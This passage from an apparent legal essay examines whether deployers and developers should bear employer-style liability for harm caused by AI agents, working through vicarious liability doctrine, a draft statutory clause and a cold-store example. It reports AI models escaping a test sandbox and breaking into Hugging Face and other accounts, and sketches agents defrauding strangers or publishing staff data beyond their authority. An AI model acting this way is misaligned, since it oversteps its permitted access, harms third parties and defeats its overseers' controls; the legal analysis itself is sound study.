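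The comparison with a contractor is less convincing. A contractor has agreed to do the job and can be sued if it goes wrong. Yao puts the developer in that position, although it may only have sold the firm software. The rule could also reward a firm for giving its agent vague instructions, which is a familiar problem with tests based on control.

The neighbour also has no access to the log, which the firm or the developer keeps. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose records are missing or incomplete, or require the company to disprove the claim. Yao acknowledges that no court has tested the framework and that it does not ensure that victims get paid. Where the liable company has no money, strict liability, compulsory insurance or a compensation fund may work better.

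### *Mobley v. Workday*

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), a federal court in California considered whether the supplier of an AI system could be liable as the legal agent of the businesses that used it. Workday provides software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and was turned down for all of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He alleges that the screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability.

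Workday argued that it was only a software vendor and that the federal discrimination statutes did not apply to it. Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the main federal claims. The statutes define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had handed Workday part of their traditional job of choosing whom to hire. The federal agency that enforces these statutes had made a similar argument, according to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*.

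Lin rejected Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination and his separate argument that Workday was an employment agency. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes her explanation that employment agencies are liable for refusing to refer candidates, whereas an employer's agent can be liable for how it carries out the employer's functions, such as hiring. She did not decide whether Workday had discriminated against anyone. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that the company must face claims over its software in California.

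The alleged agent in *Mobley* is Workday, a company that can owe duties and be sued, so the judge did not have to treat software as a person. Workday may also be liable itself because employers delegated work to it, whereas vicarious liability would make the employers liable for Workday's acts.

Suppose the developer in the cold store example ran the chillers as a continuing service instead of just selling the firm an agent. The neighbour could argue by analogy with *Mobley* that the developer had taken over the firm's job and should have the same duties. But Lin relied on the wording of the discrimination statutes, and English negligence law has no similar definition. The neighbour would have to prove that the developer had been careless, and the firm might escape liability because it had hired an independent contractor.

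## Where the comparison with the Crown breaks down

Before 1947, someone injured by a Crown servant could sue the servant but not the Crown. Someone harmed by an AI agent has the opposite problem. The cold-store neighbour can sue the frozen-food firm, which has no immunity, but not the agent, because software is not a person and owes nobody a duty.

The 1947 Act let claimants sue the Crown as well as the servant, but it did not change the servant's own liability. A claimant under section 2(1)(a) therefore still has to show that a servant or agent committed a tort. If Parliament copied this section for deployers and made any business that uses an AI agent liable as a private person would be, the new Act would change nothing, because businesses are already liable on that basis. The neighbour whose stock thawed when the agent kept starting the defrost cycle would still bear the £100,000 loss.

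Advocates of employer-type liability might answer that the agent does not need to commit a tort, because the law only has to treat its conduct as the firm's. Judges and academics have argued for decades about whether an employer takes on the employee's tort or only the employee's act.

### The employee's tort or the employee's act

On the servant's-tort theory, the employee commits a tort and the employer has to pay for it, although the employer has done nothing wrong. On the master's-tort theory, the law treats the employee's act as the employer's own, and the employer is liable only if that act breached one of the employer's own duties. According to the article *Statute and theories of vicarious liability*, both theories lead to the same outcome in most cases. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian wins on either theory because the driver and the delivery company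 both owed the pedestrian a duty of care.

The choice matters when only the employee owed the duty, as in the High Court of Australia's *Darling Island Stevedoring and Lighterage Company Limited v Long* (1957). Alfred Long, a wharf labourer in Sydney, claimed £10,000 after a loose hatch beam allegedly threw him into a ship's hold. Safety regulations required the "person in charge" to bolt such beams down before loading began, and the judges took this to mean the foreman on the spot, not the company. A jury had already rejected Long's ordinary negligence claim. He now argued that the company was vicariously liable for the foreman's breach of the regulations.

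All five judges decided against Long, but they disagreed about the theory of vicarious liability. Justice Fullagar thought that it makes an employer liable for someone else's breach of their own duty. He considered this possible because the common law had once made a husband liable for torts his wife committed before he met her. In his view, Long lost because his claim depended on the regulations, which placed no duty on the company.

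Justices Kitto and Taylor thought that an employer is responsible for what the employee did, not for the employee's liability. Even if the company was treated as having left the beam loose itself, the regulations did not require the company to bolt it. Kitto relied on *Twine v Bean's Express* (1946), in which a van driver gave a stranger a lift against orders and killed him by careless driving. The claim against the employer failed because, although the driver owed his passenger a duty of care, the employer had no reason to expect a passenger and so owed him no such duty.

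The master's-tort theory made Long's claim harder, but it would make the cold-store neighbour's claim easier. The agent owes the neighbour no duty, but the firm has a duty to take care with its neighbours' freezers. If a judge could treat switching off the freezer as the firm's own act, the judge would only have to decide whether a careful operator would have switched it off without checking for food.

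### Which theory English courts follow

English judges have used both theories. In *Broom v Morgan*, a wife could not sue her husband but recovered from his employer. Lord Justice Denning explained that an employer is liable for the employee's acts, which is the master's-tort theory.

Denning went further in a later case about a crane accident, saying that an employer remains responsible even if the employee is for some reason "immune". When that case reached the House of Lords as *Staveley Iron and Chemical Co Ltd v Jones* (1956), Lord Morton said that this was wrong where the employer's liability was vicarious. In his view, the employer was not liable if the crane driver was not negligent, and if the employee was immune, "so is the employer". Kitto thought the Lords meant only that a court must judge the employer and the employee by the same standard of care. That reading explains some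 of what they said, but it is hard to reconcile with Lord Morton's remark about immunity.

In *Imperial Chemical Industries Ltd v Shatwell* (1964), two quarry workers agreed to ignore a safety order while testing detonators. One was hurt and sued the employer, blaming his colleague. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he had knowingly accepted the risk. Because he could not have recovered from his colleague, he could not recover from their employer. Lord Pearce said that an employer is generally liable only if the employee is, but he made an exception for employees who are personally immune from being sued, which allowed *Broom* to stand.

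A later House of Lords case is very hard to reconcile with the view that only acts pass to the employer. In *Majrowski v Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Trust* (2006), an employee sued his employer over harassment by his manager. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 prohibits a person from harassing another, and the trust had not itself harassed anyone. The Lords held that an employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee's breach of this prohibition. The case summary *Employer can be liable for Managers Harassment* quotes their reasoning that vicarious liability covers breaches of statutory duties and prohibitions unless the statute indicates otherwise. On Kitto's approach, the claimant would have had to show that the prohibition applied to the trust itself.

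English courts now follow the servant's-tort theory. In *X v Lord Advocate*, the UK Supreme Court described a tort by the servant or agent as "now accepted to be a pre-requisite for vicarious liability". Australian law has moved the same way. New South Wales reversed the result in *Darling Island* by statute in 1983. The Australian Government Solicitor (2024) reports that in *Bird v DP* a majority of the High Court described true vicarious liability as attributing to the defendant another person's liability, not their acts.

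On this theory, an AI agent has no liability to pass on to its deployer because software cannot commit a tort. This is why the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does. Its reasoning would be incomplete on the master's-tort theory, because a court might still be able to treat what the software does as the deployer's act.

Stevens still defends the master's-tort theory. He argues that the usual policy reasons for vicarious liability, such as spreading losses and making a business pay for the risks it creates, do not explain why the employer's liability depends on someone else's tort, or why an employer cannot escape liability by proving that the employee would have committed the same tort without the job. If the employer pays because the job created the risk, that proof should be a defence.

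Stevens was not writing about AI, but his criticism helps advocates of employer-type liability. If judges justify the rule by the firm's benefit and the risk it created, they need a further reason to restrict it to human workers. A judge could reply that the tort requirement limits the rule, since without it an employer might have to pay for every accident at work. But a court could also limit the rule by asking whether a careful person would have done what the agent did.

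The New Law Journal describes *Shatwell* as an admission that vicarious liability rests on expediency rather than logic. If so, logic alone would not prevent a court from extending the rule to software. But the Supreme Court has recently restated the rule to require a human or corporate wrongdoer. A trial judge could not ignore that requirement, and the Supreme Court would have to reverse its position on a point it treated as settled in *X*.

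### Can software act for somebody else?

Even if English judges returned to the master's-tort theory, they would still have to decide whether software can act for somebody else. Kitto's account offers some support for the view that it can. He thought the law attributes an employee's conduct to the employer "with all its objective qualities", but without any wrongfulness that depends on the employee's personal position. It looks equally careless to stop a full freezer without checking it, whether a manager or an AI agent does so.

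Kitto also quoted *Bacon's Abridgment*, an eighteenth-century legal encyclopaedia, which explained that people ought strictly to do their own work. The law lets them use a substitute as a favour, so they should reasonably answer for what the substitute does. This reasoning applies equally to a firm that uses software to run the night shift and one that hires a manager.

But the substitutes in these authorities were people, and lawyers normally treat a thing as an instrument. If a warehouse worker drops a box with a forklift, a court treats the drop as his own act and asks whether he used the forklift carefully. If the AI agent is only an instrument, the court would ask the same about the firm, and in the defrost case the firm did use the agent carefully. The neighbour needs the court to treat the agent as a substitute, so that its careless conduct counts against the firm. No English authority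 appears to treat a machine this way.

Stevens's version of the theory has the same difficulty. He thinks the law attributes an act to the person who authorised it when someone else did it on that person's behalf. The firm authorised the agent to control the chillers. Under the older test that Stevens prefers, an employer is liable for an unauthorised way of doing an authorised job, and the repeated defrosting fits that description quite well. But his examples are employees, partners and people asked to punch somebody, all of whom can decide to act for another person. A court would have to decide whether software can do that.

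Peter Watts, an Auckland law professor who contributed to the same online discussion, would object at an earlier step in the argument. He thinks a principal is not vicariously liable for someone just because that person is their legal agent. For most torts, the agent must also be an employee or something close to one. On that view, the neighbour would have to show more than that the AI agent acted for the firm.

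### Slaves and animals in Roman law

Roman law is a useful test of whether a legal system can hold one person liable for the conduct of something without legal personality. Roman slaves were human beings whom the law treated as property, so they could not sue or be sued. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) compares AI systems with slaves who managed a fund of property called a *peculium*. The master was fully liable for contracts a slave made on his direct orders, but liable only up to the value of the fund for contracts that merely related to it.

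Those rules concerned business dealings. The closer comparison with tort is noxal liability, which applied when a slave stole or damaged something. The victim sued the owner, who could pay the damages or hand over the slave. The jurist Gaius explained in the second century that liability followed the slave. If the owner sold him, the victim had to sue the new owner, and if the owner freed him, the victim could sue the former slave directly.

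The rule about freed slaves shows that Roman lawyers thought the slave himself had committed the wrong. Because of his status, no one could sue him for it until he was freed. The owner's liability therefore depended on wrongdoing by a human being, much as the Crown's does under the 1947 Act.

The Romans had a separate action for damage done by animals. The jurist Ulpian explained that an animal cannot commit a wrong because it lacks reason. The owner still had to pay or surrender the animal, but the court did not have to find that the animal had committed a wrong.

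The lack of legal personality therefore cannot be the whole problem, since slaves also lacked it and Roman law still made owners liable for their slaves' wrongs. An AI agent is closer to an animal than to a slave in one respect, because no change of status would reveal a wrong that it had already committed. Roman law made an animal's owner liable in their own right, which is closer to strict liability than to an employer's liability for a servant.

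### Immunity and incapacity

The husband in *Broom* had an immunity, which protected him from a claim even though he had been careless. A person with an incapacity cannot commit the wrong at all. For example, a three-year-old who leaves a freezer door open needs no immunity from a negligence claim, because a child that young cannot be negligent.

In New Zealand, the Crown can be liable for the actions of some public servants who are personally immune. The Parliamentary Counsel Office's *Crown Proceedings Act 1950* (1950) makes the Crown liable in almost the same words as the UK Act, including the proviso, so a public servant's immunity would normally protect the Crown as well. Parliament inserted an exception for certain public servants in 2013. Under section 6(4A), a court deciding whether the Crown is liable for them "must disregard the immunity". Parliament added a similar rule in 2016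 for people with immunity under the Food Act 2014.

Suppose an official with that immunity runs a New Zealand government cold store and carelessly switches off a neighbour's freezer. If the judge disregards the immunity, all the elements of negligence are present. The official owed the neighbour a duty, should have known that the food would thaw, and did not look, so the Crown is liable.

If the government had used an AI agent, telling the judge to disregard an immunity would not help, because the agent has no immunity and broke no duty. That instruction works only where there is an underlying tort. For the agent's conduct to count, a legislature would have to tell the judge to treat it as if it were a tort.

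The boundary is less clear for human beings. In a 1956 case before the High Court of Australia, a husband had negligently injured his wife. Her employer had paid her compensation and wanted to recover it from him under a statute that applied where someone else had a "legal liability" to pay damages. The court held that he did not have to reimburse the employer. It discussed whether the bar on claims between spouses was only procedural, so that a tort existed but the wife could not enforce it, or meant that there was no tort between them.

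Some human employees also lack capacity. *The Nature of a Master's Liability in the Law of Tort*, an article in the *Canadian Bar Review*, discusses whether an employer is liable for a servant who is too young to be negligent or too mentally ill to understand what he is doing. Under the servant's-tort theory, the employer should not be vicariously liable if the servant committed no tort. Under the master's-tort theory, a court could hold the employer liable if the same conduct would have been careless in the employer. These servants are a better comparison for an AI agent than the husband in *Broom*, though their conduct is still human.

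### A deeming clause for AI agents

A legislature that wants employer-type liability therefore needs a deeming clause about the agent. New Zealand's section 6(3), which matches section 2(3) of the UK Act, is a convenient model. Where the law itself gives an officer a function, the Crown's liabilities are "such as they would have been if" the Crown had given the officer instructions to perform it. A clause for AI agents could use the same form:

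> (1) This section applies where a person (the deployer) puts an AI system to work for the deployer's own purposes.
>
> (2) The deployer is liable in tort for anything the system does or fails to do in the course of that work to the same extent as if an employee of the deployer had done or failed to do it in the course of employment.
>
> (3) In applying subsection (2), the court must disregard that the system is not a person and owes no duties.
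>
> (4) Nothing in this section makes the system a person or removes any other person's liability.

Under this clause, the frozen-food firm would have to pay in the original cold-store case, just as it would for its night manager.

The firm would probably have to pay in the defrost case too. A competent night manager knows that a freezer cannot stay cold if somebody keeps interrupting its cooling. A manager who did this all night to a full freezer would have been careless, so the clause would make the firm liable for £100,000 even though every human involved had taken reasonable care.

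Treating an AI agent as an employee is a bigger fiction than treating the Crown as a private person, as the 1947 Act does. If a Crown driver carelessly hits a pedestrian with a lorry, the driver, the lorry and the injured pedestrian are all real, and the Act changes only the defendant's status. Under the new clause, the judge would have to imagine an employee who committed the wrong and decide what that employee knew and intended.

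The clause does not specify how much the judge should assume the imaginary employee knew. Suppose the agent received a temperature reading from the neighbour's freezer every ten seconds but did not use the readings when it chose how to reduce the load. An employee who knew everything the agent received would have ignored thousands of warnings, but one who knew only what a person could have read during a night shift may have missed the problem without being careless.

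Some torts depend on what the wrongdoer knew or believed. Deceit, for example, requires the speaker to know that a statement is false or not to care whether it is true. Suppose the agent tells the neighbour that the freezer is working normally while the food is thawing. A judge could treat any temperature readings in the agent's records as knowledge, or decide that software cannot know anything and that the neighbour must rely on negligence.

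Mukherjee and Chang suggest substitutes for human states of mind. They would treat the goals an AI system pursues as evidence of intent, its predictions as evidence of foresight, and its safety features as evidence of care. These ideas could help a judge apply the clause, but Mukherjee and Chang want courts to look past the system to the choices of the people who built and used it, then divide responsibility among those people. They would not hold a deployer liable on the ground that the system itself behaved like a careless employee.

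They also describe a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material without permission. A judge applying the clause would have to decide whether the user had put those other agents to work. If the judge decided the user had not, a deployer could avoid liability whenever its agent delegated the harmful part of the job. The legislature could deal with this by expressly covering any system that the first agent sets to work.

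Duties that apply to a particular kind of worker would also cause trouble. If software had supervised the loading in *Darling Island*, there might have been no "person in charge" to bolt down the hatch beam. A judge might treat the imaginary employee as that person and, after *Majrowski*, hold the company liable for the breach. Or the judge might decide that the clause supplies an employee only for torts that anyone can commit, and that the legislature must amend the safety regulations separately.

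The clause would also bring in an employee's defences. Suppose one of the firm's technicians and the AI agent together bypass the safety switch on a fan, in breach of the firm's rules, and the fan cuts the technician's hand. If the technician understood and accepted the risk, a human colleague in the agent's place could rely on the defence in *Shatwell*, so the firm would not be vicariously liable. That seems fair, but a judge would first have to accept that a person can take a risk jointly with software.

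The legislature could answer some of these questions with definitions. The New Zealand Act defines "servant" to exclude judges, which avoids the main dispute in *X v Lord Advocate*. A definition of "deployer" could settle whether the firm, its contractor or the developer has to pay. It is harder to define in advance what an imaginary employee should have known on a particular night.

### The missing private rule

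The Crown Proceedings Act could be fairly short because private employers were already vicariously liable. Parliament told judges to apply the ordinary law to the Crown, so it did not have to decide when an employer should be liable or explain why. Any objection that vicarious liability was unfair applied to the general law rather than to the Bill.

A private business is not yet vicariously liable for the actions of the AI agents it uses, so Parliament cannot extend that liability to anybody else. It would first have to create the liability and defend it to every business that would have to pay.

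The argument from equal treatment is also weaker than it was in 1947. The only relevant difference between a pedestrian hit by a Post Office van and one hit by a grocer's van was who employed the driver. Victims of AI agents are already in the same position whichever private business deployed the agent. Advocates of vicarious liability therefore have to compare them with people harmed by human workers, and opponents can compare them with people harmed by ordinary machines, who usually have to prove negligence or a defective product. The 1947 Act does not help to choose between these comparisons, because a human servant caused the harm in both of the cases Parliament was trying to treat alike.

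Another drawback of borrowing the law on employees is that judges have widened it in modern times for reasons unrelated to software. If a statute tied AI agents to that law, a future decision about a priest or a delivery rider could change the frozen-food firm's liability for its software. The link might still be worth having, because it would spare Parliament from writing a complete code for AI agents.

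Judges, not Parliament, made private employers vicariously liable, so advocates could ask judges to make deployers liable in the same way. Fullagar thought the employer's rule had been adopted as a matter of policy and did not need a neat theoretical justification. But the judges who developed it were dividing responsibility between two people who could both be sued, whereas the deployer would be the only possible defendant under a new rule for software. The Supreme Court also insists that the servant must have committed a tort, which makes such a rule unlikely without legislation.

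A legislature could avoid inventing an employee by following section 2(1)(b) and (c) instead, which make the Crown liable for breaching its own duties as an employer and occupier.

Parliament could similarly give deployers a duty to see that their AI agents work with the care expected of a competent person doing the same job. The frozen-food firm would breach its own duty if its agent kept defrosting a full freezer, even if the firm had bought and tested the agent carefully. A judge would still have to compare the agent's conduct with a human worker's, but would not have to pretend that the agent had committed a tort.

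## How an AI agent differs from an employee

A deeming clause and a new duty on deployers would both require judges to compare an AI agent with a human worker. Judges have tests for whether somebody works like an employee, whether a wrong was part of the job and whether conduct was careless. But they developed these tests for people, and some are hard to apply to software.

### Who controls an AI agent

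Lawyers once distinguished employees from independent contractors mainly by control. In *Yewens v Noakes* (1880), the court described a servant as someone whose master can command how he does his work. A contractor agrees to produce a result and decides how to achieve it.

Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, similarly distinguishes ordinary machines from autonomous ones. The driver of a conventional car controls how it reaches its destination, whereas somebody who gives a self-driving car an address does not. On this view, the frozen-food firm resembles a client that has hired a contractor, because it set a goal and left the agent to work out which chillers to adjust. Yao's framework treats a loosely instructed agent the same way.

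But the firm also has powers over the agent that clients do not have over contractors and that few employers have over their staff.

| | Employee | Independent contractor | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The employer can say what to do and often how | The client specifies a result | The deployer sets the goal and limits, and the agent works out the steps |
| Monitoring | A supervisor sees some of the work | The client mainly checks the result | The deployer can record every command but may not understand the reason for it |
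| Dismissal | The employer must usually give notice and a fair reason | The client can end the contract on its terms | The deployer can stop the agent at once, but another copy will have the same faults |
| Pay | Wages | A fee, with the chance of profit or loss | None, though the deployer may pay the developer |
| Motive | Private interests that may conflict with the employer's | The contractor's own business | No private interests, though the agent may pursue its goal in unwanted ways |

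A control test can therefore support either side. The firm would emphasise how little it told the agent about running the chillers, and the neighbour that the firm could read every command and stop the agent immediately.

English judges would consider more than control. In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), a doctor who examined the bank's job applicants had allegedly assaulted many of them. According to Old Square Chambers' *WM Morrison Supermarkets Plc v Various Claimants* (2021), the Supreme Court asked whether he was carrying on business on his own account. He had other patients, charged a fee for each report and could refuse work, so the bank was not vicariously liable.

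The chiller agent has no customers, earns no fee and cannot turn down work, so it is not a contractor under the *Barclays* test. This does little to show that it resembles an employee, since a forklift truck is not a contractor either. The test distinguishes between people who run their own businesses and people who work in somebody else's, and software cannot run a business at all.

The deployer's powers also do little to help it predict what the agent will do. Mukherjee and Chang (2025) explain in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* that people set an agent's goals and limits, but its steps vary partly by chance and partly with what happened earlier in the task. If two researchers ask the same research agent about climate policy, one may receive a report built around economic models and the other a report about political feasibility. The agent may even use sources that its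 instructions ruled out.

A human night manager can also ignore instructions, but his employer has a lifetime's experience of how people behave. The employer can guess that he will be slower at four in the morning and that he will not defrost a full freezer to save electricity. It has no comparable experience of the agent, although it has a much better record of what the agent did than of what the manager did.

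How much this matters depends on why control is relevant to liability. If control matters because it shows that the work is part of the firm's business, the power to set the goal and stop the agent should be enough. If it matters because it lets an employer prevent accidents, a power to stop the agent is worth little when nobody notices the problem in time. English law leans towards the first reason, since *Cox* requires only the power to direct what a worker does. In *X v Lord Advocate*, the claimant's case was weaker because the government lacked even that power over sheriffs.

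### One fault in thousands of copies

Suppose 3,000 cold stores use copies of the same agent, and every copy has a fault that makes it keep defrosting a neighbour's freezer when the load rises high enough. On the first hot night of summer, 3,000 neighbours could each lose £100,000 of stock, a total of £300 million. Three thousand human night managers would also make mistakes, but they would make different ones on different nights.

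A firm can retrain or replace a careless manager, but if it replaces its copy of the agent with another copy, it gets the same fault. Each firm could block the defrost command once it knew about the fault, but only the developer could correct the agent itself. The developer therefore has a kind of control that an employer would normally have.

In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a case on borrowed workers, a harbour authority hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, and the driver carelessly injured a man. The House of Lords held the authority liable, not the stevedores, because the stevedores could tell the driver what to move but not how to work the crane. Similarly, the cold-store firms told the agent what to achieve, while the developer's training largely determined how it would do so. By the same reasoning, the developer would look more like the employer than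 the firms would.

That comparison has limits, because the harbour authority also paid the driver and could dismiss him. The developer does not pay the agent, and a cold-store firm may be able to keep running its copy even if the developer objects. A court might do better to follow *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), in which the Court of Appeal held two businesses vicariously liable for the same worker because both were entitled to control how he did the job. The neighbour could then treat both the firm and the developer as the agent's employer.

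Shared faults also affect what each firm ought to know. If one copy of an AI agent makes a mistake in Leeds, that is good evidence about the copy in Bristol, whereas a human manager's mistake is very little evidence about a different manager. A firm that hears about the first accident and does nothing may be negligent in its own right. The first victims have no such evidence, and later victims have it only if the news spreads. Employer-type liability would cover both groups.

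### A purchasing agent that defrauds a stranger

An employer is liable only for wrongs with a close enough connection to the job. Ramakrishnan tests this rule with the example of a user who tells an AI agent to buy party supplies online. While shopping, the agent starts an unrelated exchange with a stranger and defrauds them. He thinks the user and the developer might plausibly be vicariously liable if the fraud were closely related to the shopping, but that holding them liable for an unrelated fraud would be a very strained extension of the doctrine.

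He cites section 7.07 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, under which employees act within the scope of employment when they do assigned work or something else subject to the employer's control. They act outside it when they do something separate and don't intend it to help the employer at all.

The English close-connection test does not always give the same answer. Suppose the user has set a budget of £200, but the supplies cost £260. The agent falsely tells the shop that an earlier order arrived broken and obtains a £60 refund. The agent's job was to deal with shops, and it lied to one to do that job. If an employee did the same, the employer would be liable under either test.

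In another version, the agent raises the £60 by selling a stranger a concert ticket that does not exist. The money is for the party, so the fraud still serves the user's purpose, and an American court might decide that the agent was doing its assigned work. An English court would ask whether selling tickets is closely connected with buying balloons, and could easily decide that it is not.

Finally, suppose the log shows no link between the ticket and the party. If a human shopper had done this, neither test would make the user liable, and the shopper would presumably have kept the money. But the agent has no bank account, so the £60 would probably go into the user's. The stranger could then ask the user to return it without relying on vicarious liability.

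### Can an AI agent have an errand of its own?

The leading English authority on employees who act for private reasons is the UK Supreme Court's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc (Appellant) v Various Claimants (Respondent)* (2020). Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the supermarket, copied payroll data onto a USB stick in November 2013, published it on a file-sharing website two months later and then sent it to newspapers. He received an eight-year prison sentence, and more than 5,500 employees sued Morrisons.

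The trial judge and the Court of Appeal held the company liable, but the Supreme Court disagreed, partly because of what Skelton's job involved. UKSC Blog explains that publishing the data was outside his "field of activities" because nobody had authorised him to do it. The court also considered his motive. *No vicarious liability for a 'personal vendetta'* (Nicholls, 2020) quotes Lord Reed's finding that Skelton wanted revenge for disciplinary proceedings some months earlier.

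Lior would make the deployer of an AI agent liable for everything the agent does, because an agent has no private life and so no grudges. But Skelton's grudge was only part of the court's reasoning in *Morrison*. Even if he had held none, the court would still have had to decide whether publishing the data was part of his work.

Suppose the frozen-food firm gives its agent the staff's home telephone numbers so that it can wake an engineer in an emergency. A chiller breaks down, nobody answers, and the agent posts all the numbers on a public website with a request for help. It has no authority to publish them, but it does so to get the chiller repaired. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Law Cases* quotes the traditional contrast between an employee who is furthering the employer's business, "however misguidedly", and one who is "on a frolic of his own". The agent's conduct fits the first description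 well.

Software would be on a frolic only if it pursued a goal that nobody had set and that the assigned task did not require. This is possible because training can leave a system with tendencies its deployer neither wanted nor knew about. Ramakrishnan argues that a system capable of pursuing ends has intentions in the sense that matters to tort law. If so, a court could ask what end the agent was pursuing when it caused the harm, without assuming that it has a private life.

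It is less clear that such a frolic should excuse the deployer. When Skelton took revenge on his employer, he acted as a private individual, and his victims could have sued him personally. An AI agent cannot act as a private individual, so when it departs from its task, nobody else becomes responsible. This is a strong argument for Lior's position, but accepting it would mean that the second stage of the English test, which often protects employers, would hardly limit a deployer's liability.

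The cases about abuse suggest a narrower rule. The immigration officer in *Bethel* was not serving his employers' purposes when he raped a detainee, but he misused powers they had given him. A court could ask whether an AI agent caused harm using the access and authority its deployer had given it. If the firm gave the chiller agent an email account for dealing with neighbours, it would be liable for false emails the agent sent about a neighbour's food. This rule would work less well where the agent obtained the access for itself.

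### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that were supposed to be taking a test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous AI system had entered part of its infrastructure, but did not know who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models.

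Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it. The company had been testing how well they could exploit flaws in software, and had switched off safeguards that normally stop them from doing so. The test was supposed to run in an isolated environment, but the models found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI later reported that the models had also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services.

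OpenAI built the models and was using them for its own purposes, so the case does not raise the usual question of whether to treat the developer or the deployer as the employer. The hard question is whether the break-in was part of the models' work.

A human equivalent would be a security company that tells an employee to practise hacking on its own test computers. He gets out of the test network and breaks into another company to steal the answers to the exercise. The victim would argue that hacking was his job and that he was trying to complete the exercise his employer had set. The security company would argue that it had authorised him to attack only its test computers. It could add that stealing the answers did nothing for its business, because the exercise was meant to show what he could do without them.

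The company's second argument is stronger for a human employee than for the models. The employee might have cheated for private reasons, such as to impress his manager or win a promotion. OpenAI says the evidence suggests that its models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. They had no career to advance and were pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them.

An English judge would probably find the connection close enough. OpenAI had set the models to break into computers, and the harm occurred because they broke into the wrong ones. Although they were not using access OpenAI had given them, breaking into systems without permission was the skill under test, and *Bethel* confirms that a ban on particular conduct does not by itself put that conduct outside the job. The result might be different for an agent that was told to book a hotel room and hacked the hotel's systems to get a better rate.

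Hugging Face might not need vicarious liability, because OpenAI chose to switch off the safeguards and relied on an isolated environment that failed. Those decisions could support an ordinary negligence claim, although the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as believing that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". A lack of malice would be no defence to a vicarious liability claim, which depends on the wrongdoer's conduct, not the employer's state of mind.

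### Intention and carelessness

The Hugging Face models were at least pursuing a recognisable goal. Ramakrishnan thinks this makes intentional torts fairly easy to apply to AI systems. If a model hires a hitman, a court can see that the killing was part of its plan, whether or not the model is conscious. Deceit is harder to apply because it also depends on what the speaker knew or believed. The agent's log of temperature readings might provide some evidence of that.

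Letting victims sue for intentional torts would make a practical difference, because negligence law often gives no remedy for the same harm. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user tells an AI agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent defrauds an innocent person to do so. The victim has lost only money, and American law generally doesn't make people liable for carelessly causing purely financial loss unless they have a special relationship with the victim. English law takes a similar approach.

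Ramakrishnan illustrates the problem with a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. One parrot escapes and says something intelligent-sounding about the market, and a listener loses money by following it. The trader owes the listener nothing, even if he carelessly let the parrot escape. Most people would see a great difference between the parrot and an AI system that defrauds someone, but the existing rules treat the parrot's owner and the AI system's developer the same way.

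Another of his examples is a shop that uses an AI agent to detain suspected shoplifters. The agent malfunctions and locks in an innocent customer. If a security guard had done this, the shop would be vicariously liable for false imprisonment. But most authorities recognise no duty of care to avoid accidentally imprisoning someone, so the customer may have no negligence claim against a developer that failed to test the agent properly.

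Ramakrishnan accepts that vicarious liability could fill these gaps. But he would rather extend the developer's duty of care, partly because vicarious liability would not cover a testing company or data supplier whose carelessness contributed to the harm.

Ramakrishnan finds it much harder to say when an AI system has been careless. Sometimes a model seems to consider a risk and give it too little weight, and a court could plausibly call that negligent. At other times it produces an answer, such as a medical diagnosis, and no one can follow how it got there. He thinks the question of whether such a model was negligent is hard to answer in practice and may make no sense.

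That objection is weaker than it looks, because judges do not usually need to know what a careless person was thinking. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent driver, although she was doing her best. Abbott applies the same idea to machines, arguing that an accident victim does not care what a computer was "thinking", only what it did. A court still needs a way to decide what an AI agent should have done, and the main proposals differ on whether to assess its overall record or the particular mistake.

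### One mistake in 40,000 commands

Suppose night managers switch off the wrong chiller once in every 10,000 commands, and the agent does so once in every 40,000. If the agent makes this mistake and £100,000 of the neighbour's stock thaws, was it negligent?

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, would treat an AI system as negligent if it causes injury more often than all the people and AI systems that do the same kind of thing, taken together. He thinks that comparing AI only with people would set too low a standard, because AI should often do better. There are often too few other AI systems to compare it with those alone.

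If the agent gives a share *s* of all commands and night managers give the rest, the combined rate is an average of *s*/40,000 + (1 − *s*)/10,000 mistakes per command. The table applies this formula to three markets and adds a fourth in which a better agent has replaced the managers.

| Who gives the commands | Combined rate of mistakes | Is the agent negligent? |
|---|---|---|
| Half managers, half the agent | 1 in 16,000 | No |
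| One-tenth managers, nine-tenths the agent | About 1 in 31,000 | No |
| Only the agent | 1 in 40,000 | No |
| Half the agent, half a rival that errs once in 200,000 commands | About 1 in 67,000 | Yes |

The agent makes the same mistake equally often in all four markets. Under Diamantis's standard, none of its mistakes is negligent until a better rival takes a large enough share of the work, and then all of them are. This gives developers a reason to keep improving their systems, as Diamantis intends, but it also means the neighbour's claim may depend on the market share of the software other cold stores use.

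The third row shows a problem that Ramakrishnan calls circular. He imagines that nearly all competent doctors use the same model to diagnose an illness. The model makes a mistake, and an injured patient claims the model was negligent. If the court compares the model with the profession, it is mostly comparing the model with itself, and the patient cannot win. A single agent that took over the whole cold-storage industry would be equally safe from criticism, even if its developer could easily have made it better.

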